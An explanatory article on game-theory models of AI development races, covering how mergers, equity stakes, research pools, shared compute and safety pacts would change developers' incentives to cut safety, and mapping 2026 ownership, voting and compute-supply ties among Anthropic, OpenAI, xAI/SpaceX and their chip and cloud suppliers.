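# AI race models when developers form alliances

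## What do AI race models assume, and what would an alliance change?

An AI race model is a game-theory model in which several developers compete to be first with a very powerful AI system, and each chooses how much safety to give up for a better chance of winning. Safety work uses time, staff and computers that could have gone into finishing sooner. If the first to finish takes most of the reward, a developer that spends three extra months on testing may miss out on nearly all of it. But a dangerous system can hurt the careful developers as well as the careless one that built it.

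Leaders of AI companies describe their position in much the same way. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a race to the bottom "spurred by commercial incentives" can make AI's risks more acute. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that a slightly slower pace might be good but "would require some coordination".

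Most AI race models don't allow for coordination between developers, who share nothing, own no part of one another and sign no agreements. An alliance is any lasting tie between developers that changes what one gains or loses from another's success. A race without alliances is a useful baseline for seeing what they would change.

### A race between two developers

A game consists of players, the choices open to each player, and a payoff for each player under every combination of choices. The payoff is a number that measures how good the outcome is for that player.

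In a simple race model, two developers, A and B, can each be careful or hasty. The first to finish gets a prize worth 10 and the other gets nothing. A careful developer's system is always safe, but a hasty developer's system ends in disaster 40% of the time, and then nobody gets anything. A hasty developer always finishes before a careful one, and two developers who make the same choice each win half the time.

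If both developers are careful, each has a 50% chance of winning a prize of 10, so each has an expected payoff of 5. If only A is hasty, A is certain to win and has a 60% chance of keeping the prize, so A's expected payoff is 6. If both are hasty, each has half that expected payoff, or 3. The table lists A's payoff first.

| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
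| A is hasty | 6, 0 | 3, 3 |

A does better by hurrying whatever B does. If B doesn't hurry, A gets 6 instead of 5, and if B hurries, A gets 3 instead of 0. The same is true for B, so both hurry, each gets 3, and there is a 40% risk of a disaster that neither wanted. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, which means that no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and choices has at least one equilibrium, provided players may randomise. His theory assumes "the absence of coalitions", with each player acting "without collaboration or communication with any of the others". In a cooperative game, players can communicate and form coalitions, which an umpire enforces. Most AI race models are non-cooperative, so they have no coalitions or umpire.

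### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

Much of the later work starts from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short report by the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Its model lets safety vary continuously, instead of offering the two choices above, and allows any number of teams to race.

Each of n teams has a capability c, which represents how quickly it could build the AI if it took no precautions. Capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and is independent of the other teams' capabilities. Each team picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety), and the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the losers' precautions.

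The larger μ is, the more skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is large, a developer can rarely overtake a more skilled rival by skipping precautions. When μ is close to zero, skill hardly matters, and in the only equilibrium no developer takes any precautions.

A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e = 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e = 1, it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. A purely commercial race in which the loser gets nothing has an enmity of 1, even if the teams do not hate each other.

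Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team could be in this position if it knows its budget well but has no idea how hard the problem is. Under this assumption, all teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. We can find s by having one team cut its safety by a tiny amount ε and adding up the effects.

1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ.
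2. Winning is worth s to it, and losing to a rival with the same safety level is worth (1 − e)s. The difference is es, so the extra chance of winning brings in ε × es/μ.
3. With probability 1/n the team would have won anyway, and in that case its AI is now more likely to fail by ε. This costs it ε/n.

At the equilibrium the gain and the cost cancel out, so es/μ = 1/n, and therefore

s = μ/(en),

or full safety if μ is at least en. The risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en).

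The number of teams matters only in the third step. In a crowded race, each team rarely wins, so it rarely suffers the consequences of its own lack of caution, but a small cut in safety still raises its chance of winning by as much as it would with fewer teams. With μ = 1 and e = 1, three teams each choose a safety level of one third, and the risk of disaster is 67%. With two teams, the risk is 50%.

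Now suppose that each team knows its own capability, x, but not those of the others. The same balance of gain and cost gives

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1),

again with a ceiling of 1. Weak teams gamble and strong ones can afford to be careful. To get the overall risk, Armstrong and his co-authors averaged over the capability of the winner. The risk is 1 − nμ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] when μ is below en − e + 1, and (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)μⁿ] when it is above.

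If everyone knows everyone's capability, the race comes down to the top two teams. Call the gap between them Δ. To overtake a leader whose safety is s, the second team must drop to a safety level just under s − Δ, and winning is then worth about s − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. It gives up the chase when these are equal, which happens at

s = Δ/e.

The leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity (e), up to a maximum of 1. The leader therefore takes large risks when a follower is close behind and none when its lead is at least e. The average risk is 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] when μ is below e. When μ is above e, the average risk is that amount plus (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)μⁿ].

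With μ = 1 the three formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row, which surprised the authors. They drew more practical advice from the other two columns, the number of teams and the enmity between them. To reduce the number of teams, they recommended encouraging groups to merge. To reduce enmity, they suggested building trust, sharing technologies or discoveries, starting joint projects and agreeing on common aims.

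The one exception to the advice on numbers is when teams know only their own capability and μ is large. Extra teams then make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats a large field. At μ = 10 and e = 0.5, for example, the formula gives a risk of 0.75% with two teams and 0.04% with five.

Alliances were discussed from the start as advice, but they were not part of the game. To study a merger in this model, one solves it again with one fewer team. This assumes that merging makes a team no stronger, since the merged team draws its capability from the same range as every other team, and the answer can change once teams differ in strength. The model also doesn't show whether the two teams would want to merge.

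### Races in which developers imitate success

In the other early family of models, developers don't calculate an equilibrium. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whoever is doing well, so successful strategies spread through a population.

Two developers compete in a race of W rounds. In each round a developer plays SAFE, which has a cost, or UNSAFE, which is free and multiplies its speed by a factor v greater than 1. The two also split a small income each round from the AI products made so far, in proportion to their speed. Whoever completes all the steps first gets a large prize, and they split it if they tie. A developer that always plays UNSAFE loses everything with probability p, and one that plays it half the time runs half that risk. Others may also discover the unsafe work in any round, which wipes out that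 round's income.

In a short race, the prize outweighs everything else. Two unsafe developers finish v times as fast as two safe ones, but they lose the prize with probability p. Safety is therefore better for the pair when v(1 − p) is below 1, that is, when p is above 1 − 1/v. For safety to spread by imitation, p must exceed a higher threshold, 1 − 1/(3v). This is because a safe developer gets half the prize against another safe one and nothing against an unsafe one, while an unsafe developer that keeps the prize gets all of it against a safe one and half against another unsafe one.

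If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Han and his co-authors called the range between them the dilemma zone, where everyone would do better if all were safe but unsafe behaviour takes over. They also tried a conditional strategy that starts with SAFE and then copies the opponent's last move. In a short race it did not move the thresholds, because an unsafe opponent gets ahead in the first round and stays ahead. The dilemma zone grew when there were more than two developers.

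Below 33%, haste is better even for the group in this model. But welfare here is the racers' average payoff, so harm to anyone outside the race does not count, and in the main version a setback hits only the developer who caused it. Han and his co-authors also tested a version where the racers share the damage, and the short-race results held. In a very long race, yearly income matters more than the distant prize, and safe strategies do well. Where the danger is small, more risk-taking would even raise welfare in such a race.

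A follow-up paper, *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020), placed the developers in a network. Unsafe play became much rarer when a few developers had very many connections and most had few. The paper mentions that real development teams form alliances. In the model, however, linked developers race each other, so it shows the effect of unequal competition.

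*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how people behave in a similar race. Participants played in pairs, and the main analysis included 338 people. A Safe choice moved a player one step, and an Unsafe choice moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of ending it. The experimenters set the maximum risk of a setback at 10%, 60% or 90%, and expected people to play more safely when the risk was higher.

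They found no difference between 60% and 90%, and participants' general taste for risk did not predict their choices. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had done so in the previous round, with odds about 1.8 or 1.9 times as high in the fullest regressions. Players who were behind also took more risks, but this result was less certain, reaching statistical significance in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. The researchers had not planned these tests beforehand, and individuals playing a short game are very different from companies. But if developers react to each other's last move more than to the size of the danger, an alliance that changes what they expect from each other could matter a good deal.

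### Four assumptions of independence

Both families treat developers as independent in four ways.

AI race models assume that a developer profits from its own success and has no share in anyone else's. In the Armstrong model, a rival's success affects a developer's payoff only through the enmity parameter e, which is fixed in advance and is the same for every pair of developers.

AI race models also assume that teams have separate resources. Each team's capability is an independent draw, so a breakthrough at one team doesn't make the others more capable, and a chip shortage at one doesn't make a shortage at another more likely.

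In AI race models, each developer chooses its own level of safety, taking the others' choices as given. Han and his co-authors write that "each participant acts by herself".

The models also assume that developers make no agreements with each other. A developer can be careful in the hope that others will be too, but it cannot make its caution conditional on an enforceable promise.

Two newer models improve on the Armstrong race in other ways, but both still start with separate firms, each with its own payoff. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, pointed out that everyone in the Armstrong race chooses once, so nobody can watch a rival and respond. They let two firms decide when to stop, and found that when the danger is high, a firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival also stops. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, combined a contest for a prize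 with a hazard that all developers share.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, relaxed the assumption about payoffs. In their version of the Armstrong race, developers promise in advance to give a share τ of the winner's prize to good causes. Winner and losers alike get some value from the donation, so less depends on who wins, and the teams behave as if their enmity had been multiplied by (1 − τ)/(1 − τd). Here d measures how poor a substitute the donation is for having the money, from 0 if it is just as good to 1 if it is worthless to them. With half the prize pledged and d = 0.4, an enmity of 1 becomes 0.625. For three teams that know neither their own capability nor their rivals', with μ = 1, this lowers the risk of disaster from 67% to 47% without any team merging with another or agreeing to a level of safety. But the promise takes effect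 only if every competitor signs, which is a demanding condition in a real industry.

### Five forms of alliance

Alliances among developers come in five forms, and they break different assumptions.

| Form | What it is | Assumption it breaks | What changes in the Armstrong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger | Two developers become one decision-maker with one payoff | Separate decisions, and with them separate payoffs and resources | n falls by one |
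| Research pool | Developers share findings, staff or models but remain separate firms | Separate resources | Capabilities move closer together |
| Equity stake | One developer holds a share of another's profits, with or without votes | Separate payoffs | e falls for the owner of the stake |
| Shared compute | Rivals depend on the same chip maker, cloud or data centres | Separate resources | Capabilities depend on a common supply |
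| Safety pact | Firms that otherwise compete agree on pace, testing or precautions | No agreements | Members choose s together |

The boundaries are blurry. A stake with votes gives its owner some say over the rival's decisions, so it is a step towards a merger. A silent stake, which carries no influence, changes only the payoffs.

If A and B merge, their single owner chooses care, because a certain prize of 10 is better than a 60% chance of it. If each instead holds a silent stake of one fifth in the other, being hasty against a careful rival yields 4.8, because a fifth of the expected 6 goes to the rival. That is less than the 5 each gets when both are careful, so mutual care becomes an equilibrium, which it was not without the stakes. Mutual haste remains a dangerous equilibrium, because a developer that turns careful alone gives up 3 and gets only its fifth of the rival's expected winnings,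 1.2.

A pact needs a penalty for breaking it. A penalty above 1 is enough to keep a developer careful as long as it trusts the other to be careful. The penalty must be above 3 to make care the better choice even when the other cheats. But the developers have no equivalent of Nash's umpire to impose it. A shared chip supplier might fill that role if it could withhold computing power from a developer that cut corners. If it simply sells to both, rushing remains as advantageous as before.

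Research pools are the hardest to judge because the two models give different results. If A and B share everything they find, so that a hasty developer no longer gets ahead, haste brings only an even chance of winning and a 40% risk of ruin. Haste is then worth 3, compared with 5 for a careful rival, so neither developer has a reason to choose it. In the Armstrong race with known capabilities, a pool that lifts the second team towards the first narrows the lead Δ. The leader's safety is Δ/e, where e is enmity, so halving the lead halves safety unless enmity also halves. The results differ because of what the developers share. The first pool removes the advantage of cutting corners, while the second evens out skill but leaves cutting corners as effective as before, so a small risk is now enough to decide the race.

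All this assumes that every developer belongs to the alliance, but often there will be an outsider. Take three teams with μ = 1, e = 1 and no knowledge of capabilities. If two of them merge, the third raises its safety level from one third to one half because it has one fewer rival. If two instead sign a pact and keep to full safety, the outsider's best reply, calculated from the same payoffs, is a safety level of about 0.69. It then wins 63% of the time, and the risk of disaster for everyone is about 19%, compared with 67% with no alliance. Each member of the pact could still do better by secretly breaking it.

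## How are the leading AI developers tied to one another in 2026?

The examples so far gave each pair of developers one tie, but real developers often have several. Amazon owns part of Anthropic, rents computers to it, sells its Claude models to cloud customers for a fee, and competes with it through its own Nova models. Amazon also owns part of OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main rivals.

The best records are on Anthropic, which published a prospectus in the autumn of 2026. Companies that sell shares to the American public must publish this document, which describes their owners, contracts and risks. Information about OpenAI is less complete, and some of the figures below are estimates.

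### Who owns Anthropic

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced the next day that the public offering had raised about $93.5 billion at $83 a share. Seven of its suppliers also bought $26.0 billion of non-voting shares at the same price, in a private sale alongside the public one. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding it Up*, a newsletter that analyses company filings, listed what each of them paid:

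| Buyer | Paid | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $10.0 billion | Cloud computing and its own AI chips, called TPUs |
| Nvidia | $10.0 billion | AI chips |
| AMD | $2.5 billion | AI chips |
| Broadcom | $1.0 billion | Leased computing systems |
| Micron | $1.0 billion | Memory chips |
| Microsoft | $1.0 billion | Cloud computing |
| TSMC Partners | $0.5 billion | Chip manufacturing |

Amazon and Google are Anthropic's largest outside owners. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, reports from the final prospectus that Amazon would hold 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%. The banks running the sale then used their option to buy another 147 million shares, which lowered the two stakes to about 14.5% and 13.3%. At the offer price, Amazon's shares were worth about $161 billion and Google's about $147 billion. Amazon had invested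 about $18 billion and Google about $33 billion.

Amazon's stake in Anthropic will probably grow. Part of Amazon's money went into convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Some of the notes converted when Anthropic listed, and the rest could still become about 1.55 billion shares. If they all converted at once, Amazon would own 23.6% of Anthropic, but a contractual cap of 12% limits how many can convert at a time. Amazon already owns more than 12% of the shares in issue, so the cap presumably counts shares that Anthropic has yet to issue. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that Google also has a cap, of 14.99%.

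Fortune (2026) reported that Google pledged up to another $40 billion to Anthropic in April 2026, with $30 billion of that depending on milestones. Microsoft and Nvidia had pledged $5 billion and $10 billion in late 2025. Cape Fear Advisors infers that Nvidia's purchase in November probably fulfilled its pledge. The purchase gives Nvidia about 0.9% of Anthropic.

### Which Anthropic shares carry votes

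Owning shares usually brings votes in proportion, but Anthropic has separated the two. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of share:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
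| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders, which holds the only share | 50.1% of the vote on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The founders therefore win any general vote on which they agree, however many shares other people buy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, has the power to elect most of the board. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the original filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the Trust will take over once enough founders have left.

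Amazon and Google own non-voting shares. If either sells to an unrelated buyer, the shares generally become Class A shares and gain votes, but the founders keep 50.1% of the votes.

The two companies have other ways to influence Anthropic. Many customers buy Claude through their Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud accounts, and the cloud company keeps a fee. These sales made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue between January and September 2026, up from 11% in 2023. They also let the cloud companies see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic warned investors that the resulting conflicts of interest were "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate".

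### Who owns OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, controls OpenAI. After a restructuring in 2025, it held about 26% of the company and Microsoft held 27%. But according to Pritchard's *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (2026), only the Foundation appoints the board. At the end of 2025, the Foundation's shares were worth about $140 billion, and it had rights to further shares worth about $27 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

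Both percentages have fallen since, because OpenAI has issued new shares. OpenAI's February announcement, *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), lists $110 billion of new investment, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and the Japanese investment company SoftBank. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, put the resulting stakes at about 23% for Microsoft, 13% for SoftBank, 6% for Amazon and 4% for Nvidia. The SoftBank figure comes from the company's disclosures, but the other three are rough estimates that assume all the promised money arrives.

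Amazon paid its full $50 billion investment in OpenAI sooner than the contract required. It paid $15 billion at first, and the other $35 billion was to follow if OpenAI listed its shares or made a major AI breakthrough. Neither had happened by the end of July, but Amazon paid in full and received a stake of about 5%. This account comes from the Financial Times, as reported by 张 in *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, an article on a Chinese financial news site.

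The same article shows how a supply contract can bring more power than shares do. Microsoft could not appoint OpenAI's board, but it had a nearly exclusive right to provide OpenAI's cloud computing, which let it get in the way of OpenAI's partnership with Amazon. Microsoft considered suing over the deal, and Amazon agreed to pay the full amount only after Microsoft and OpenAI had renegotiated their contract in April 2026.

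OpenAI's deal with AMD lets the developer buy a stake in the chipmaker, rather than the other way around. The two companies announced in October 2025 that OpenAI could acquire up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for a nominal price. OpenAI earns the shares in stages as it installs AMD's chips and AMD's share price reaches certain targets.

OpenAI and Anthropic have no known stake in each other, but Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have all invested in both. Amazon has put nearly three times as much money into OpenAI as into Anthropic, but its stake in Anthropic is worth several times more.

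### xAI inside SpaceX

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, became part of SpaceX in February 2026. Elon Musk controlled both companies. This was a merger in the ordinary sense, but it did not reduce the number of teams in the race, because SpaceX had no competing AI developer of its own. Unlike the merger that Armstrong and his co-authors recommended, it left every rival in place and gave one of them a richer parent.

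*Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes* (Dina, 2026) reported in August that Nvidia also owns shares in SpaceX. Nvidia therefore has money in three competing developers and sells chips that all three use.

### Who supplies the computers

Anthropic has promised to spend far more on computing than it has earned. Its purchase and lease obligations came to $900.9 billion in November 2026 and run as late as 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was about $17.0 billion, which would come to about $68 billion over a year, slightly less than the payments due in those twelve months.

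The headline total includes some contracts that may never take effect. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that about $213.8 billion of an earlier, almost identical total depended on conditions, such as a supplier obtaining financing, or on contracts that could still be cancelled.

The largest contracts are these:

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Ways out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic pays the difference if it uses less |
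| Broadcom | About $125.2 billion in rent | Five-year leases | Varies with the lease |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 to 2029 | Either side may give 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to fix it |
| Microsoft | At least $47.2 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | A breach by Microsoft, or capacity it has not delivered |

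*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the terms for the three cloud companies, except for the Microsoft amount, which Anthropic raised in its final prospectus. Anthropic has also arranged to buy more Google TPU capacity, starting between 2028 and 2031, for an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion.

The SpaceX contract is unusual because SpaceX competes directly with Anthropic and has no known stake in it. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in June that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month for access to SpaceX's supercomputers. The two companies then signed further deals. By October, these allowed Anthropic to buy up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). At full delivery, that is about $3.1 billion a month.

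According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), neither side can give notice before January 2027. After that, SpaceX could take the computers back within months and use them for Grok, but it would lose a lot of money. One unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

Cape Fear Advisors compared the yearly value of each Anthropic contract with the supplier's total revenue. The SpaceX contract equaled 63% of SpaceX's revenue, and the Broadcom contract equaled 39% of Broadcom's. The figure was about 4% for Google's parent company Alphabet, 2% for Microsoft and 1.5% for Amazon. The big cloud companies could therefore do without Anthropic's business much more easily than SpaceX could. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that its suppliers might "prioritize their own compute needs".

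The best-known figures for OpenAI's cloud contracts date from 2025, and later deals may have changed them. Microsoft announced in October 2025 that OpenAI had committed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. A month later Amazon announced a contract with OpenAI worth $38 billion over seven years. Press reports put OpenAI's contract with Oracle at $300 billion over about five years.

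OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the three months to September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). Nvidia has also offered OpenAI a backstop, a promise to step in if OpenAI cannot meet its obligations. Dina reported that Nvidia had cut the backstop from $250 billion to under $120 billion.

### Circular financing

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer that then spends money on the supplier's products. The agreement between AMD and Anthropic is a clear example, because one contract covers both halves:

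1. In July 2026 the two companies signed a hardware supply agreement. As part of it, AMD committed to buy up to $5.0 billion of Anthropic's stock.
2. In November AMD paid $2.5 billion for about 30 million Class N shares, which met part of that commitment.
3. Anthropic can use the cash for any purpose, including AMD's hardware. Its purchases still depend on terms such as price and financing.
4. Whatever Anthropic spends on the hardware goes back to AMD as revenue, and AMD keeps the shares.

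Nobody can show that the same dollars return to AMD, because Anthropic pools its money. But AMD has helped pay for its own sales, and it now has two reasons to want Anthropic to do well.

Deals like this have an innocent explanation. A fast-growing developer needs chips before it has the revenue to pay for them, and its supplier may understand the business better than a bank does. But these deals can also make sales look healthier than demand from outside the circle would justify, and if the customer fails, the supplier loses both its investment and the sales. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes loops that are a sign of a healthy industry from those that may reflect market concentration or an attempt to inflate market value.

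Suppliers' investments in Anthropic are small compared with its spending obligations. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that Amazon's $18 billion consisted of $8 billion in convertible notes and $10 billion in preferred stock. That would cover about 16% of the $110 billion that Anthropic must spend with Amazon. The $26 billion from the seven suppliers is less than 3% of Anthropic's total obligations. Most of the money will have to come from customers, lenders and other investors.

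Suppliers can also support a customer without buying its shares. Epoch AI, a research institute, described how investors lent $34.5 billion to a specially created company, AI XPV Platform. The company buys Google TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's rent repays the loans. Broadcom, which helps make the TPUs, lowers the interest rate by supporting $30 billion of the debt. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom could bear part of the loss.

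### The ties between pairs of firms

Any map of these ties is incomplete. Cen and colleagues automatically searched public documents for links among about 9,700 organisations, and they warn that private deals are missing. Even public companies often leave out names. Cape Fear Advisors counted 18 ties between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and hosts, and found that both sides had named only four of them in their 2026 filings. Alphabet, for example, refers to Anthropic as "a private company".

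The table below covers the main pairs as of early December 2026. Nvidia mostly makes chips, but it also develops models, and Cen and colleagues included it among their 36 major model providers.

| Pair | Ownership | Voting rights | Compute supply | Rival models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | Amazon owns about 14.5% of Anthropic | None | Amazon supplies at least $110.0 billion to April 2036 | Yes |
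| Google and Anthropic | Google owns about 13.3% of Anthropic | None | Google supplies at least $121.3 billion to July 2033 | Yes |
| Microsoft and Anthropic | Microsoft owns a small stake in Anthropic | None on the shares it bought in November | Microsoft supplies at least $47.2 billion to June 2033 | Yes |
| Nvidia and Anthropic | Nvidia owns about 0.9% of Anthropic | None | Anthropic uses Nvidia chips, largely through cloud companies and SpaceX | To some extent |
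| SpaceX and Anthropic | No known stake | Not applicable | SpaceX supplies up to $120.5 billion through 2029 | Yes |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Microsoft owns about 23% of OpenAI (estimate) | Does not appoint the board | Microsoft supplies cloud computing, no longer almost exclusively | Yes |
| Amazon and OpenAI | Amazon owns about 5% of OpenAI | Does not appoint the board | Amazon supplies cloud computing | Yes |
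| Nvidia and OpenAI | Nvidia owns about 4% of OpenAI (estimate) | Does not appoint the board | Nvidia supplies chips | To some extent |
| AMD and OpenAI | OpenAI can earn up to about a tenth of AMD | Ordinary AMD shares, once earned | AMD supplies chips | No |
| Nvidia and SpaceX | Nvidia owns shares in SpaceX | Musk keeps control | Nvidia supplies chips | To some extent |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | No known stake, but three large investors in common | Not applicable | Neither supplies the other, but both rent from Amazon and Microsoft | Yes |

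## Why do separate developers go faster than they would together?

Developers that own no part of one another have two reasons to hurry. Some of what a developer gains from a head start comes at a rival's expense, and some of the danger it creates by hurrying falls on that rival. A single owner of both companies would gain nothing if one took the prize from the other, and would bear all of the danger. An alliance can weaken one of these reasons without affecting the other, so it helps to know how strong each is.

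### Patent races

Economists studied a similar problem, the patent race, long before AI developers did. In a patent race, several firms research the same invention, and only the first to finish gets the patent.

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, modelled a race between n identical firms. Firm i spends money on research, which gives it a chance h_i of making the discovery in each unit of time. Spending more raises h_i, though beyond some point each extra dollar adds less. Firm i wins the race with probability

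h_i / (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_n).

Suppose three firms each have a discovery rate of h = 0.2 a year. Each wins with probability one third, and the expected wait for the discovery is 1/0.6 years, or 20 months. If one firm doubles its rate to 0.4, its chance of winning rises to one half, and the other two drop to a quarter each. The expected wait falls to 15 months, so the firms as a group get the same prize five months sooner. But the firm that sped up also took a one-sixth chance of winning from its rivals, and it has no reason to count their loss. Loury found that each firm therefore spends more than would be best for the firms jointly.

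Loury also found that each firm spends less when it has more rivals, although the discovery still comes sooner because more firms are looking for it. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market structure and innovation*, reached the opposite conclusion about each firm's spending. The results differ because the two models assume firms pay at different times. Loury's firms pay for all their research at the start, so a new rival lowers a firm's chance of winning but not its costs, and the firm buys less research. In Lee and Wilde's model, firms mostly pay as they go and stop as soon as anyone wins. A new rival still lowers a firm's chance of winning, but it also shortens the time the firm expects to pay and raises the risk that someone else will win while the firm waits, so the firm spends faster.

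Both results appear in a small example where the prize is worth 100, a firm that spends x has a discovery rate of √x/10 a year, and discounting and fixed costs are ignored.

| Firms | Each firm's spending, paid at the start | Each firm's spending per year, paid until someone wins |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5 | 11.1 |
| 3 | 11.1 | 16.0 |
| 4 | 9.4 | 18.4 |

Without discounting, the firms as a group don't care when the discovery comes, so a joint owner would spend almost nothing. All the spending in the table comes from the contest incentive, which is a firm's gain from taking the prize from a rival by being faster.

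Neither model describes much of a race. As Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues pointed out in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), a firm's past research has no effect on its present chance of discovery, so no firm can pull ahead. Finishing quickly also endangers no one in either model.

### A race with a shared danger

Gan's model includes both a head start and a danger. It covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of N developers chooses a fixed share x of its computers to use for capability research. Safety research gets 5%, and customers use the rest. Computing power doubles every six months whatever the developers do.

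With a research share of 50%, the takeoff period lasts 18 months. For other shares, Gan's assumptions about research imply an arrival date, in months, of

T(x) = 12 log₂(1 + 1.83√(0.5/x)).

Halving a developer's share from 50% to 25% delays its arrival only from 18 months to 22.1 months, because a slower developer has more computers by the time it reaches the later stages.

A catastrophe, such as losing control of an AI, destroys the value of every developer, including those that did not cause it. The hazard is the rate per month at which this happens, given that it has not happened yet. It comes partly from using a dangerous system and partly from training a stronger one. Adding up the hazard over the takeoff period gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

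Safety research makes all later systems less dangerous. A year of it at the usual research share of 5% cuts the later hazard to about 36% of what it would have been. Delay gives developers time to learn, but it also adds months with systems that are already dangerous. At a research share of 50%, one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard by about 0.108 through extra knowledge and raises it by about 0.026 through longer exposure. Gan calls the net saving the value of a month, V, which here is about 0.083, or 8.3% a month, allowing for rounding. V shrinks as developers slow down, so eventually another month is not worth the wait.

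At the end, one developer wins a commercial prize Π, and every developer also has a business worth B, provided there has been no catastrophe. Arriving early improves the odds of winning but doesn't guarantee it. Developer i wins with probability

p_i = e^(−κT_i) / (e^(−κT₁) + … + e^(−κT_N)),

where κ measures how much a head start counts. If κ = 0, the prize is a lottery, and if κ is very large, the first to arrive almost always wins. Gan's value of 0.075 is in between. A developer that arrives a year before two level rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third if all three arrive together.

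Each developer tries to maximise the product of the probability that no catastrophe happens, a discount factor e^(−rT) for the wait, and its expected reward Πp_i + B.

### The racing hurdle

Suppose all N developers are level and one of them considers arriving slightly sooner. Per month saved, it faces one cost and two gains.

1. If every developer sped up, the cumulative hazard would rise by V. One developer speeding up alone accounts for 1/N of that, so its cost is V/N.
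2. It gets its reward sooner, which is worth r, the monthly discount rate.
3. Its chance of winning rises by κ(N − 1)/N². Compared with its expected reward of Π/N + B, this is worth κ(N − 1)π/N, where π = Π/(Π + NB) is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain.

The developer stops speeding up when the cost equals the gains. Multiplying both sides by N gives

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

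The right-hand side is the racing hurdle, the cut in hazard that a developer requires before it accepts one more month of delay. Developers go faster when this hurdle is higher.

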